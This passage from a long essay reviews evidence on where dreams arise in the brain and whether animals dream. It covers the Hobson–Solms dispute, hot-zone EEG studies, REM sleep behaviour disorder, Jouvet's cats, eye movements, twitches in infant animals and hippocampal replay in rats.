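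Domhoff describes patients on high doses of another class of antidepressant, the monoamine oxidase inhibitors, who lost almost all REM sleep for months with no apparent ill effects. Early researchers expected people deprived of REM sleep to stop dreaming and to hallucinate by day. Later experiments did not support this, even in people with schizophrenia.

### Hobson against Solms

The patients were at the centre of a long and bad-tempered dispute about where in the brain dreams begin. In 1977 Hobson and his colleague Robert McCarley proposed that they begin in the pons. According to their theory, called activation-synthesis, the pons sends irregular bursts of activity during REM sleep to the forebrain, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. The forebrain then produces a dream by making the best sense it can of this noise. The theory was meant to explain why dreams jump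 about and defy logic. Hobson also attributed their oddity to the chemistry of REM sleep, in which the brain has plenty of acetylcholine but little serotonin or norepinephrine. He later accepted that the forebrain has more control over REM sleep than he had thought, but he still held that dreams begin in the pons.

Solms drew the opposite conclusion from his patients, who had stopped dreaming although their pons was intact. In *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms* (2001), he argued that the brainstem can cause dreams only through a second mechanism in the forebrain, which probably depends on dopamine. He traced this mechanism to the ventral tegmental area, a group of midbrain cells whose fibres pass through the frontal white matter that was damaged in some of his patients. When people are awake, the same system drives them to seek things they want.

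According to this theory, REM sleep is the most common trigger for dreaming, but there are others. For example, some people with epilepsy have nightmares when a seizure occurs during NREM sleep in brain regions involved in emotion.

Domhoff observes that the two proposed starting points are only a few centimetres apart. The difference mattered so much to Hobson and Solms because of Sigmund Freud. Hobson openly wanted to discredit Freud's view that dreams express hidden wishes, and an origin in the brainstem seemed to do that. Solms thought that a link with the brain's seeking system supported Freud's view. Domhoff argues that neither conclusion follows, because where a dream starts cannot show whether its content means anything. Finding that out requires comparing people's dreams with their waking lives.

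The evidence has gone against the predictions Hobson's theory makes about what dreams are like. He and McCarley expected dreams to include a lot of movement, such as flying, because the brain's balance system is active in REM sleep. In 1970 Frederick Snyder described 635 dream reports that his group and others had collected by waking 58 young adults from REM sleep. Only one was a flying dream. The most common activity was talking, most of the settings were ordinary, and judges rated most of the dreams as having little or no bizarreness. Researchers who woke people right after unusual patterns of eye movement found nothing in their dreams that matched those patterns.

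Solms's theory also has weaknesses. The fibres deep in the frontal lobes do not all carry dopamine, so damage there does not isolate the effect of dopamine. Such damage also tends to leave people apathetic, and apathetic patients may make little effort to recall their dreams.

Hobson and Solms still agreed that the forebrain produces the dream, whatever triggers it. Researchers should therefore be able to find a difference between the forebrains of dreaming and non-dreaming sleepers, even when both are in the same stage of sleep.

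### Slow waves at the back of the cortex

The most influential attempt is *The neural correlates of dreaming* (Siclari, Baird and colleagues, 2017). Earlier brain-imaging studies had mostly compared REM sleep with NREM sleep or waking, but those states differ in many ways besides dreaming. Siclari's group instead compared awakenings from the same sleep stage that were followed by a report of an experience with those that were not.

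The researchers recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes, far more than the handful needed to score sleep stages, to estimate which part of the cortex a signal came from. A 1.5-second sound woke each person at irregular intervals through the night. Over an intercom, an experimenter asked what had been going on just before the sound, and classified each answer as an experience with content, a white dream (an experience whose content the person could not recall) or no experience. In the first experiment, 32 people gave 233 usable reports. In the second, seven people who had practised reporting their dreams at home for two weeks slept in the laboratory for five to ten nights each and gave 815.

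The researchers then examined the last 20 seconds before each awakening for slow activity (1–4 Hz). Large slow waves appear in NREM sleep because many neurons alternate together between being able to fire and being silent. The silences interrupt communication between areas of cortex, and many researchers suspect that this is how deep sleep can abolish consciousness.

Slow activity was lower before people woken from N2 reported an experience than before they reported nothing, but only towards the back of the brain. The area covered much of the occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex, and extended up into the parietal lobe. It includes regions where electrical stimulation during surgery can make a patient feel detached from the room, as if in a dream. Siclari and colleagues call it the posterior "hot zone".

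The pattern was the same for white dreams as for dreams with content, which suggests it does not depend on remembering the details. It also appeared in the same place in REM sleep, but that comparison included only ten people because people rarely wake from REM sleep with nothing to report.

If the finding is right, it explains how people can dream in both REM and NREM sleep, which look very different on an ordinary EEG. In NREM sleep, a patch at the back of the cortex may be free enough of slow waves to support an experience while the rest is full of them. This would explain NREM dreams without assuming hidden REM sleep. In REM sleep, an occasional increase in slow waves in that patch would leave a person with no experience at all.

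Researchers disagree about whether this area is the whole basis of dreaming. Lampros Perogamvros, one of Siclari's co-authors, told a reporter that the results show consciousness depends on a restricted posterior region. In The Scientist's *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold replied that this went too far and that the data show only that the region is "involved in the process". Siclari and colleagues acknowledge that some dreams may need additional areas, and that part of the hot zone may help prepare dreams unconsciously.

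### Predicting a dream before the sleeper wakes

In the third experiment, the researchers monitored the hot zone in real time in seven new volunteers. A program woke the volunteers from NREM sleep when slow activity there fell below one threshold and fast activity rose above another, and it predicted that they would report an experience. When the reverse happened, it predicted that they would report none.

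After the researchers discarded awakenings with poor recordings, 62 remained. The program predicted an experience 36 times and was right 33 times (92%). It predicted no experience 26 times and was right 21 times (81%). Overall, it was right 54 times out of 62 (87%). If the opposite was true each time the program was wrong, the sleepers had an experience on 38 of the 62 occasions, so guessing "experience" every time would have been right 61% of the time.

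The result is impressive, but the program made predictions only when activity in the hot zone was extreme. Slow activity there was about ten times as strong when the program predicted no dream as when it predicted one. When the researchers behind the DREAM archive tried to classify ordinary awakenings, using only three electrodes, they did little better than chance in NREM sleep. Hot-zone activity may predict dreaming well when it is extreme but poorly for much of the night.

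### Decoding what a dream is about

Siclari and colleagues also compared what people had been dreaming about in REM sleep with their fast brain activity (25–50 Hz), which usually reflects neurons firing more. When a dream included faces, this activity was stronger in an area of the temporal lobe that responds to faces in waking life. It was stronger in an area that handles language when the dream included speech, and in a parietal area involved in perceiving space when the dream had a definite setting. When people described their experience as more like thinking than perceiving, the activity was stronger towards the front of the brain.

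These differences were small and came from only seven people. The researchers tested them under a looser statistical standard than the main result, on the grounds that they already knew where to look.

In 2013 Horikawa and colleagues put three volunteers in a magnetic resonance scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow through the brain, woke them repeatedly as they were falling asleep, and asked them what they had been seeing. The researchers also scanned the volunteers while they were awake and looking at photographs, and used those scans to train a program to recognise categories of object from activity in the visual cortex. They then gave the program a scan from just before an awakening and two categories, one of which the volunteer had mentioned. The program picked the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

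An accuracy of 60 per cent falls far short of reading a dream, and the images came from the first minutes of sleep, when dreams are short and often static. The result is still useful because the program was trained only on brain activity from waking sight. If it could identify an image from the sleeper's brain activity before they woke, the sleeper probably didn't make up that part of the report on waking. This is good evidence against Goblot's idea that people produce their dreams as they wake. It is weaker evidence against Dennett's idea, because the visual cortex might process a face without the sleeper experiencing one.

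### A blinded test

*The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020), which Stucky describes, put the claimed EEG signs of dreaming to a stricter test. A team in Finland supplied the recordings, and the analysts had to pick out the dreams without seeing the dream reports. The first author, William Wong, later led the DREAM paper.

Nine people each contributed six one-minute recordings, 54 in all, from N2 or N3 sleep in the first hours of the night. Three of each person's recordings came from before a report of a dream and three from before a report of no experience. The analysts used a program to sort the recordings into two groups by similarity, then used published findings, such as those of Siclari's group, to decide which group contained the dreams. After each attempt, the Finnish team gave them another clue.

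| What the analysts knew | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the recordings | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| Which recordings formed a pair, one with a dream and one without | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Also which pairs came from the same person | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Also which recordings from each person belonged together | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| The complete dream and no-dream groups, without labels | 1 | 0 |

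None of these scores differs reliably from guessing. The first attempt failed because the program sorted the recordings by person, putting the dream and the dreamless sleep in the same group in 24 of the 27 pairs. Brain waves differ more from person to person than between dreaming and dreamless sleep.

Although the last failure looks the most damning, it is weak evidence against the hot-zone measures. The analysts had all the dreams in one group and all the dreamless sleep in another, and used the measures to decide which was which. They chose wrongly, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being wrong.

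The test was also harder than Siclari's in several ways. The Finnish team used 25 EEG electrodes, too few to locate activity precisely. With nine people, they had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large. They also chose only static dreams, in which nothing moves or develops, and these may differ little from having no experience.

Wong and colleagues offer another explanation, which would undermine the hot zone if it is right. Sleepers report fewer dreams from deeper NREM sleep, and depth varies considerably even within a stage. Less slow activity before a dream report might therefore mean only that the person was sleeping more lightly. The Finnish team matched the dream and no-dream recordings for sleep stage, which may have removed the difference that other researchers found.

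This explanation fits the NREM evidence well, including the real-time test, in which the program woke people to collect dreams when slow activity was low. It does not explain as easily why the difference was confined to the back of the brain in N2, or why the same area stood out in REM sleep, where scorers do not measure depth by slow waves.

The study *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* tested a measure of how varied and unpredictable the EEG signal is. Complexity was lower in N2 and N3 than in waking, but in N2 it did not differ at any electrode between people who reported dreams and people who did not.

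Bréchet, Brunet and colleagues (2020), in *EEG microstates of dreams*, found support for the hot zone. They divided the EEG into brief, stable patterns across the scalp, each lasting a fraction of a second. In NREM sleep, a pattern originating in the occipital region was less common before dream reports, and a frontal one was more common. They interpret each pattern as a sign that its region is shut down, so the back of the brain would be freer to produce a dream while the front stays shut down and the person stays asleep. However, they used recordings that Siclari's group had collected, so this is not an independent confirmation.

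### Dreaming or remembering?

Besides the failed test, Ruby objects that Siclari's group should not have claimed to identify the neural correlates of dreaming, meaning the brain activity that goes with dreaming itself. People who report no dream may have had one and forgotten it, so Ruby argues that the group's comparison can at best reveal what brain activity goes with recalling a dream on waking.

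Fourteen earlier studies had used the same method, and Ruby complains that the 2017 paper cites none of them. The results of those studies and of later ones were inconsistent, though some of the later studies partly replicated Siclari's findings. Wong and colleagues compared five sets of results from NREM sleep, and all five linked dream reports to reduced slow activity. But one group located the reduction at the front and centre of the head, and two others found it in frontal and temporal areas. Only the two analyses by Siclari's group put it mainly at the back.

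Siclari and colleagues partly answer the point about memory. If the hot zone reflected the recall of dreams, it should look different when people remember a dream's content than when they know they dreamed but have lost the content. Slow activity there was equally low in both cases. The two cases differed in fast activity in frontal and parietal areas, which the researchers link to memory. This answers the point except for people who forget so completely that they do not know they dreamed.

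The question is not settled. In 2025 Stucky named the posterior hot zone as the leading candidate from studies with many electrodes, but cited a review that found no consensus. The evidence favours some role for the back of the cortex, since patients who lost their dreams often had damage there too, but nobody can yet reliably tell from a sleeper's brain activity whether they are dreaming.

### Dreams in sleepwalkers

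Sleepwalking offers another way to study experience in NREM sleep. It begins when a person partly wakes from deep sleep. In the 1960s, researchers treated sleepwalkers as unconscious automatons, largely because they thought deep sleep was dreamless. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 people with sleepwalking or related disorders, again using 256 electrodes. The volunteers slept in the laboratory for a night and again after about 25 hours without sleep, when the researchers played increasingly loud tones to provoke episodes. As soon as an episode ended, someone called the person's name and asked what they had been experiencing.

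The researchers collected 75 clear episodes, nearly all from N3 sleep. Most were short bouts of confusion in which the person opened their eyes, looked around or talked. Nobody left the bed. The researchers managed to interview the person after 57 of the episodes.

In 32 cases (56%) the person described an experience, in 14 (25%) they were sure they had experienced something but could not say what, and in 11 (19%) they had experienced nothing. Many of the experiences involved urgent situations. One patient had to save ladybirds from dying, and another was looking for a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. Others were only an image of cookies or a thought about taxes.

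The EEG resembled the one Siclari's group had found for ordinary dreams. In the 20 seconds before the first movement, the back of the cortex had less slow activity and more fast activity if the person later reported an experience. People who could also say what the experience was about had more activity around the right hippocampus before they moved. This again suggests that having an experience and remembering its content depend on different parts of the brain.

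The support is limited because Siclari was the senior researcher on this study too, the method was largely the same, and the contrast depends on seven people's 11 episodes without experience. Independent laboratories still need to repeat the original work.

In ten of those 11 episodes the person seemed surprised, for example by starting or looking around, and in nine the person talked. Four looked frightened. One man remembered only turning over, though he had sat up in bed with a look of fear on his face. If a person can do all this and report no experience, an animal's startled or fearful movements in sleep are weak evidence that the animal is experiencing anything.

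### Judging an animal by its body

The outward signs of REM sleep are not much better evidence of dreaming. Brainstem circuits produce the limp muscles and darting eyes, while evidence from humans indicates that dreams arise in the forebrain, perhaps mainly at the back of the cortex. People with brain damage can stop reporting dreams and still show these signs. People who show none of them, including most people in N2 sleep, report experiences more often than not.

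Suppose a researcher watches a sleeping cat whose eyes are moving and whose paws are twitching. People are more likely to report a dream when woken from REM sleep than from N2, but the researcher could not find out whether the same odds apply to cats. The cat might also have experiences during the long, still periods of NREM sleep, and the researcher would probably not count these experiences.

If the hot zone findings are confirmed and cats have an equivalent region, recording from a cat's cortex would be a better test of whether it is dreaming than watching its paws. The test would be harder in an octopus, which has no cortex, because researchers would first have to work out which part of its brain does the same job.

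## Movements during sleep and acted-out dreams

A cat in REM sleep twitches its paws but does not get up, because its brainstem blocks most of the signals that would move its muscles. In the 1960s, researchers in Lyon damaged the part of the brainstem that does this, and their cats got up and hunted while asleep. People often cite this experiment as evidence that animals dream. The strength of that evidence depends on which part of the brain produces the movements. Some of the best clues come from human patients with a similar disorder, who can describe their dreams.

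### How the brainstem blocks movement

*A Neurologist's Guide to REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* traces the block on movement to a small group of cells in the pons, just below a nucleus called the locus coeruleus. Shortly before REM sleep starts, these cells excite two sets of inhibitory neurons, one in the medulla (the lowest part of the brainstem) and one in the spinal cord. The inhibitory neurons act on the motor neurons, whose fibres run out to the muscles, and hold their voltage further than usual from the level at which they fire. A signal that would normally bend a leg then has little or no effect, and the muscles go slack. A second system suppresses walking and other large movements at their source.

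The block spares the eye muscles, and other muscles still twitch when brief bursts of glutamate, an excitatory chemical, reach the motor neurons and overcome the inhibition, according to *REM Sleep at its Core*. *Pathophysiology of REM sleep behaviour disorder* (Alpin, Jovanoski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 80–90% of REM sleep is "tonic", meaning the quiet intervals between bouts of twitches and eye movements.

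### Jouvet's cats

In 1965 Michel Jouvet and Delorme reported the effects of damaging the region just below the locus coeruleus in cats. According to Manger and Siegel's *Do all mammals dream?*, the cats kept their muscle tone in REM sleep, walked about, and seemed to chase and attack things that were not there. Handwerk (2022), in *Animals dream too*, adds that they jumped, groomed themselves and fought off invisible threats. Jouvet called this "oneiric behaviour", from the Greek word for a dream, and later used it to investigate what cats dream about.

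If the damage only removed the block, a healthy cat's brain must also produce signals for stalking and pouncing during REM sleep, but these signals normally do not reach the muscles. This inference is reasonable, but it does not establish that a dream produces the signals.

In 1982 Joan Hendricks, Adrian Morrison and Graziella Mann compared cats with damage at different places in the pons. All of the cats kept their muscle tone in REM sleep, but their behavior depended on where the damage was. Some only jerked their limbs and raised their heads, while others looked around as if searching, walked or attacked.

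The two systems that block movement could explain this. Damage to the first alone would let through loose movements, while damage that also affected the second would free the circuits for walking. The walking circuits can work without the forebrain. Alpin and colleagues describe experiments on cats whose forebrains had been surgically disconnected from the rest of the nervous system. Activating the cuneiform nucleus, a small area in the upper brainstem, made these cats walk.

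If a cat's dream determined what it did, it is odd that its behaviour depended so much on where the damage was. Someone who thinks the cats were dreaming could reply that they all had similar dreams, and that the damage determined how much of the dream reached the muscles. The cats' behaviour fits either view.

### People who act out their dreams

In 1986 Carlos Schenck, Mark Mahowald and colleagues described a similar condition in people, REM sleep behaviour disorder. Patients keep some muscle tone in REM sleep and may punch, kick, shout or leap out of bed, sometimes injuring themselves or the person beside them. About 1% of adults over 50 have the disorder. Most patients go on to develop Parkinson's disease or a related illness. In *REM Sleep Behavior Disorder*, Schenck (2002) attributes this overlap to strong connections between the brain systems that control movement and those that control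 REM sleep.

Patients who wake after an episode often describe a dream that fits what they were doing. One man with Parkinson's disease dreamed that caimans were attacking his canoe. In reality he was sitting on the bed, rowing without paddles and shouting for help, and he threw a heavy oak bedside table across the room. A retired carpenter dreamed he was building a staircase. On the laboratory video he whistled, seemed to draw and take measurements, and then hammered at nothing for almost ten minutes. His wife thought he was awake and told him to keep still until the nurse came. He took several seconds to react, then said he had been asleep.

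The usual explanation is that everyone's dreams produce signals like these, and that the disorder lets them reach the muscles. But losing the block is not enough to cause the movements, because some people keep a good deal of muscle tone in REM sleep and hardly move. It is also unclear why people with Parkinson's disease, who move slowly when awake, can move almost normally during an episode. Alpin and colleagues mention a proposal that the motor cortex bypasses the diseased circuits during REM sleep.

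### How well the movements match the dreams

Stories like the carpenter's are a biased sample, because people remember and retell the episodes that fit. In *Can observers link dream content to behaviours in rapid eye movement sleep*, Valli, Frauscher and colleagues (2012) collected movements and dreams systematically. They filmed six patients over 23 nights and woke them ten minutes into each REM period after the first. Of 35 awakenings, 17 yielded both a movement on video and a remembered dream. Seven judges then watched each clip and tried to pick the matching dream from four reports.

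On average, the judges were right for 39.5% of the 17 clips, compared with 25% for guessing. Their success ranged from 0 to 100% and depended mainly on how clear the report was and how specific the movement was.

One clip shows why the task was hard. The sleeper raised both arms for several seconds, grabbed at something and moved their lips. In the dream, competitors in a race jumped into floating tubes, paddled across a lake and then cycled home over a narrow bridge, jostling for first place. The reaching and grabbing fit the dream, but a judge could hardly have guessed the rest from the video. Most clips showed movements at least as simple, and elaborate scenes like the carpenter's were rare. The result supports a loose connection between movement and dream, at least in these six people.

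The evidence that patients with the disorder have unusually violent dreams also looks weaker when researchers collect dreams systematically. *Dreaming in Parasomnias* (Fasiello, Scarpelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. Patients who recalled past dreams often described attacks by people or animals. But when patients and healthy people wrote down their dreams every day for three weeks, the two groups reported similar amounts of threat and aggression. The patients' dreams that came with movement contained more aggression than their other dreams. Patients may act out their most violent dreams, or they may be more likely to wake from a violent episode and remember it.

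### Do the eyes follow the dream?

Everyone's eyes move freely during REM sleep, so these movements might reveal something about ordinary dreams. *A New Test for an Old Theory About Dreams* (Yong, 2022) traces the scanning hypothesis to Kleitman, who suggested that the movements reflect "where and at what the dreamer was looking". To test it, researchers woke people just after an eye movement, asked which way they had been looking in the dream, and compared the answer with the recorded movement.

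The results varied widely. Mota-Rolim (2020), in *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming*, reports a match of 70–80% in the first studies, from the 1950s and early 1960s, but only 9–32% in two later ones, which was no better than chance. One difficulty is that people look at things by turning the head as well as the eyes. In REM sleep the neck muscles are slack, so someone who dreams of turning to look at a door on the left may move their eyes only a little, or not at all.

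Leclair-Visonneau and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by studying 56 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who can move their necks during REM sleep. They recorded the patients' eye movements in four directions and compared them with the patients' actions on video. In 19 sequences, rapid eye movements accompanied an action with an obvious goal, such as climbing a ladder or blowing a kiss. Of these eye movements, 82% were in the direction of the action, or 90% when the researchers counted only the ones they considered decisive. Scientific American's *Night sight* (2010) explains the logic with a sleeper who mimed smoking. If his eye movements were random, he might well stub out his imaginary cigarette to the right while looking left.

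The researchers also recorded 17 healthy people, whose eye movements were similar in number and complexity to the patients'. They concluded that the eyes probably behave the same way in ordinary REM sleep. The finding is limited because it depends on 19 sequences and because the eyes made no rapid movements during about 40% of the patients' actions.

Plenty of evidence also indicates that rapid eye movements can occur without anything to look at. Newborn babies make them, and so do people who were born blind and have no visual dreams. Cats still make them after the visual cortex is removed, and even when only the lower part of the brain remains. *Phasic REM* mentions an infant who made them despite hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres. In monkeys, the two eyes sometimes move in different directions during REM sleep, so they cannot both be fixed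 on the same object. People also report visual dreams from NREM sleep and from tonic REM sleep, when the eyes are still.

The hypothesis has some newer support. LaBerge and colleagues asked lucid dreamers to follow a moving target in a dream. The dreamers' eyes moved smoothly, as they do when a person watches a real moving object, whereas the eyes of people who only imagine a moving target make small jumps. In mice, the direction of the eye movements in REM sleep matches a change in the activity of cells that track which way the head is pointing. Hong, Fallon and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness*, also point out that areas of the human brain that combine the senses and represent the body become more active at the moment the eyes move in REM sleep.

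LaBerge and colleagues concluded that only some eye movements scan the dream scene, which seems to fit the evidence best. Even those may match the scene without responding to it. Isabelle Arnulf, a co-author of the 2010 study, suggests that a brainstem generator sets off images, sounds, limb movements and eye movements in parallel. Darting eyes are poor evidence that an animal is dreaming, because a brain with almost no cortex can produce them too.

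*The Case of the Disappearing Spindle Burst* offers a simpler explanation for many of the movements, that they are twitches of the eye muscles, much like limb twitches.

### Twitches and the map of the body

Blumberg has spent much of his career studying why infant animals twitch so much in active sleep. His group traced the path of a twitch in newborn rats. It starts in the red nucleus, a group of cells in the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, and a signal runs down to the spinal cord and makes a limb jerk. Sensors in the limb then send a signal back up through the external cuneate nucleus, a relay station in the medulla, to the cerebellum and the cortex. Activity in the pup's motor cortex peaks more than a tenth of a second after the twitch, so the cortex is responding to the movement and cannot have caused it. In older experiments on animals, twitches continued after surgeons had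 removed or disconnected everything above the brainstem.

The brain treats this feedback differently in sleep and waking. When an animal moves while awake, its brain uses a copy of the movement command to cancel the resulting sensations, which makes unexpected ones easier to notice. *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements* shows that this filtering happens in the external cuneate nucleus, a sensory relay station, and that sensations from sleep twitches pass through it. In *Developmental 'awakening' of primary motor cortex to the sensory consequences of movement*, Dooley and Blumberg (2018) recorded from neurons in the part of the motor cortex that later controls the front leg. In pups eight to ten days old, the neurons responded strongly to twitches but not to waking movements. By day 12 they responded to waking movements too.

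Blumberg proposes that the nervous system learns from twitches how the body is connected. A sleeping pup usually twitches a few muscles at a time, with little else going on, so its brain can learn which sensation follows which movement. The best evidence is an experiment described in *Large Scale Cortical Functional Networks Associated with Slow-Wave and Spindle-Burst-Related Spontaneous Activity*. Each time a two-week-old pup's tail twitched, researchers blew air at the side opposite the direction of movement, reversing the normal feedback. The pups later made more mistakes when pulling their tails away from something unpleasant.

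Human babies show a similar sequence. In 2007 Milh and colleagues found that when premature babies moved a hand or foot spontaneously, a burst of activity usually followed in the matching area of the cortex on the other side of the brain. Some researchers think twitches help build the cortex's map of the body even before birth. Researchers cannot run the air-puff experiment on babies, so the evidence that human twitches have this function is indirect.

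A pup's twitches during sleep begin in the brainstem and are most frequent at an age when its motor cortex does not yet control its movements, so they do not require a dream. A puppy or baby that kicks in its sleep may only be exercising the connections between its muscles and its brain.

### Does the dream move the body, or the body shape the dream?

Blumberg and Plumeau (2016) also apply this work to patients in *A new view of "dream enactment" in REM sleep behavior disorder*. They criticise the usual explanation for assuming that the motor cortex causes the patients' movements. They point out that stimulating certain parts of the brainstem makes rats and monkeys defend themselves or attack in ways strikingly like the patients' behaviour. The brainstem may therefore cause many of the movements directly. Sensations from the moving limbs may then influence the dream, so that a man might dream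 of fighting off an attacker because his arm was already swinging.

This reversal is hard to rule out because it also predicts that movements and dreams will match. The match that Valli and colleagues measured fits both accounts, as do the stories about caimans and staircases.

Critics reply that circuits for defence and attack might explain a punch, but many of the movements are too elaborate to come from the brainstem alone. Patients have smoked imaginary cigarettes, dealt cards, given lectures and inspected troops. They speak in grammatical sentences with the right gestures and intonation, which requires the cortex.

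The order of events in some dreams also seems to favour the usual explanation, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. One patient dreamed that a government minister reproached him for not greeting an old friend, so he shook the minister's hand. On the video he sat up, shook an invisible hand and said "Good day!" He described the dream afterwards, so his brain could have added the reproach to explain the movement once his hand was moving.

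Recordings of brain activity are also inconclusive. Alpin and colleagues report that the motor cortex of patients in REM sleep shows patterns like those that accompany voluntary movement in waking, but they add that these patterns may result from the failed block in the brainstem. *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* (Reid, Sattler and Dooley, 2026) reports that in rats, activity in the motor cortex still lags behind activity in the red nucleus as the animals mature. This supports Blumberg's view of twitches, but it is weaker evidence about a carpenter in his seventies, whose motor cortex has controlled skilled movements for decades.

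The two accounts are compatible, and each is probably right about some of the movements. Jerks and simple flailing may well start in the brainstem and then be incorporated into a dream, while speech and skilled actions probably start in the forebrain. Jouvet's cats are hard to assign to either account, because stalking looks elaborate, but brainstem stimulation can produce hunting and defensive behaviour.

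### What movement alone can show

Like the cats, a few patients act in their sleep but cannot report a dream. *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015) describes 289 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, eight of whom had recalled no dreams for at least ten years. Four of the eight could not remember ever having had one. All eight argued, fought or spoke in their sleep, yet they reported no dream even when they woke suddenly from REM sleep. The researchers concluded that these people dream but forget their dreams.

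That is plausible, because the eight behaved like other patients, most of whom can describe a dream. But it assumes that such behaviour always comes with an experience. The sleepwalkers who talked or looked frightened and then reported no experience are a reason to doubt this, although they were in NREM sleep.

The cats' behaviour is good evidence that a sleeping brain can organise a hunt with no prey present. To conclude that they experienced the hunt, we must also assume that a cat's brain produces experience in the way a person's does, and we cannot test that assumption by watching their movements. The same problem applies to the changing skin patterns of a sleeping octopus, whose brain is far less like ours.

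### The monkey that pressed a bar

One experiment seems to go further, because it gave an animal a way to report what it saw. As the experiment is usually described, researchers trained a monkey to press a bar whenever an image appeared on a screen. The monkey later pressed the bar during REM sleep, as though it were seeing images in a dream.

Manger and Siegel call the monkey bar-pressing study "often quoted, but apparently never published" and trace it to a second-hand description by Luce in 1976. The experiment probably goes back to C. J. Vaughan, who reported "behavioral evidence for dreaming in rhesus monkeys" in a brief 1964 conference abstract. No full paper seems to have followed, so other researchers cannot check how many monkeys took part, how often they pressed the bar in NREM sleep, or how the experimenters identified the sleep stages.

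Even a full report might not settle the matter, because the monkey had practised the movement many times and practised movements can recur in sleep. In one experiment, researchers taught a sequence of large arm movements to 20 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder and 19 sleepwalkers, then filmed them asleep. None of the people with the disorder obviously repeated the sequence, but one sleepwalker raised both arms into the starting position and moved as if gently pressing a button. If the monkey was doing something similar, it was repeating a practised movement, and the press was not a sign that it saw an image.

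A better version would need to distinguish between the two possibilities, for example by training the monkey to make one response to faces and another to landscapes, then checking whether activity in its visual cortex matched the response it made in its sleep. The response would also have to use movements that REM sleep doesn't block, and Manger and Siegel suggest eye movements or breathing.

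## Brain activity that repeats waking experience in sleeping mammals and birds

A monkey that presses a bar in its sleep may only be repeating a habit, and a twitching paw does not identify any past event. Researchers can learn more by recording individual neurons in a sleeping animal and checking whether they repeat a pattern from a particular waking experience, such as a run round a familiar track. They have found this repetition, called replay, in rats, mice, bats and people, and a looser form of it in songbirds. Researchers could use replay to learn what an animal dreams about, provided that the animal experiences it.

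### Place cells and how researchers detect replay

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus each fire mainly when the rat is in one particular spot, such as near the food well. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry explain in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) that these place cells quickly form a new arrangement of firing locations when the rat enters an unfamiliar enclosure. A researcher who records enough of them can work out where a moving rat is from their firing alone.

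In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time in rats as they slept, foraged on a raised platform, and slept again. Cells with overlapping places fired together as the rats foraged. They also tended to fire together in the later sleep but not in the earlier sleep, so the link probably came from the experience.

Researchers have since compared whole sequences of firing. Suppose five place cells, A to E, fire at places 40 cm apart along a straight track. When a rat runs the track at 40 cm per second, they fire in the order A, B, C, D, E, one second apart, so the sequence takes four seconds. Later, while the rat is asleep, a researcher records a burst in which they fire in the order A, B, D, C, E within a fifth of a second.

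Five cells can fire in 120 different orders. Five of those, the exact order and the four with one neighbouring pair swapped, match the run at least as well as this burst. A match this good would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. If the burst is a replay, it covered 160 cm in 0.2 seconds, 20 times faster than the rat's four-second run.

One such burst proves little, because among 500 random bursts about 21 would match as well. Researchers need more matches than chance would produce, and they estimate chance by shuffling their data, for example by assigning each cell's firing to a different cell. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that some shuffling methods make replay too easy to find, and suggest accepting only events that pass tests using several methods. Most recent studies go beyond the order of firing by estimating which position on the track the firing most likely represents in each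 hundredth of a second, then testing whether those positions move steadily along the track.

### Rats in REM sleep

Most of the early work concerned NREM sleep. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally Structured Replay of Awake Hippocampal Ensemble Activity during Rapid Eye Movement*, looked for much longer sequences in REM sleep. They trained four rats to run round a circular track for food. Each run covered three quarters of the circle, so the starting point changed each time and repeated every four runs. The rats did about 40 runs a day, and the researchers recorded 8 to 13 place cells per session while the rats ran and while they slept before and after running.

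The researchers slid the firing pattern from a whole REM episode, which lasted between one and about four minutes, along the waking recording in one-second steps to find the best fit. They also tried stretching and compressing the pattern. They then compared the fit with four kinds of shuffled data and kept the least favourable of the four scores.

Brain activity during 20 of 45 REM episodes (44%) matched activity during running, compared with about two matches expected by chance. The matching patterns usually unfolded at about the original speed or somewhat slower, taking 1.4 times as long on average. In one case, two minutes of REM sleep corresponded to 75 seconds on the track.

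The matches came almost entirely from sleep before the day's running. Half of the 38 REM episodes recorded beforehand matched, but only one of the seven recorded afterwards did. Louie and Wilson propose that the patterns had persisted from previous days, when the rats had done the same task. To check this, they gave one rat three unfamiliar tasks. None of the 15 REM episodes recorded before these tasks matched them, although about half of the same episodes matched the familiar task.

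This check also indicates that the matches did not come merely from sliding and stretching a pattern until it fit something, because the same search found nothing when the rat had no experience to replay. But the search also found nothing in the three REM episodes recorded after the new tasks, so the study offers almost no evidence that rats replay newly learned tasks during REM sleep.

### Faster replay in NREM sleep and quiet waking

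In NREM sleep, replay occurs mainly during ripples, which are bursts of very fast oscillation in the hippocampus that last around a tenth of a second. A typical replay event takes 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about 20 times faster than the original experience.

Many laboratories have reported this finding, so it is much better replicated than Louie and Wilson's. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites experiments in which disrupting ripples impaired animals' memory and prolonging them improved it. In 1999, Kudrimoti and colleagues looked for replay in REM sleep and found none. Louie and Wilson replied that the earlier group had tested only whether cells fired at nearly the same moment, which would miss a pattern spread over a minute. Their point is fair, but 17 years later Ólafsdóttir and colleagues could still cite only one study for the natural speed of REM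 replay.

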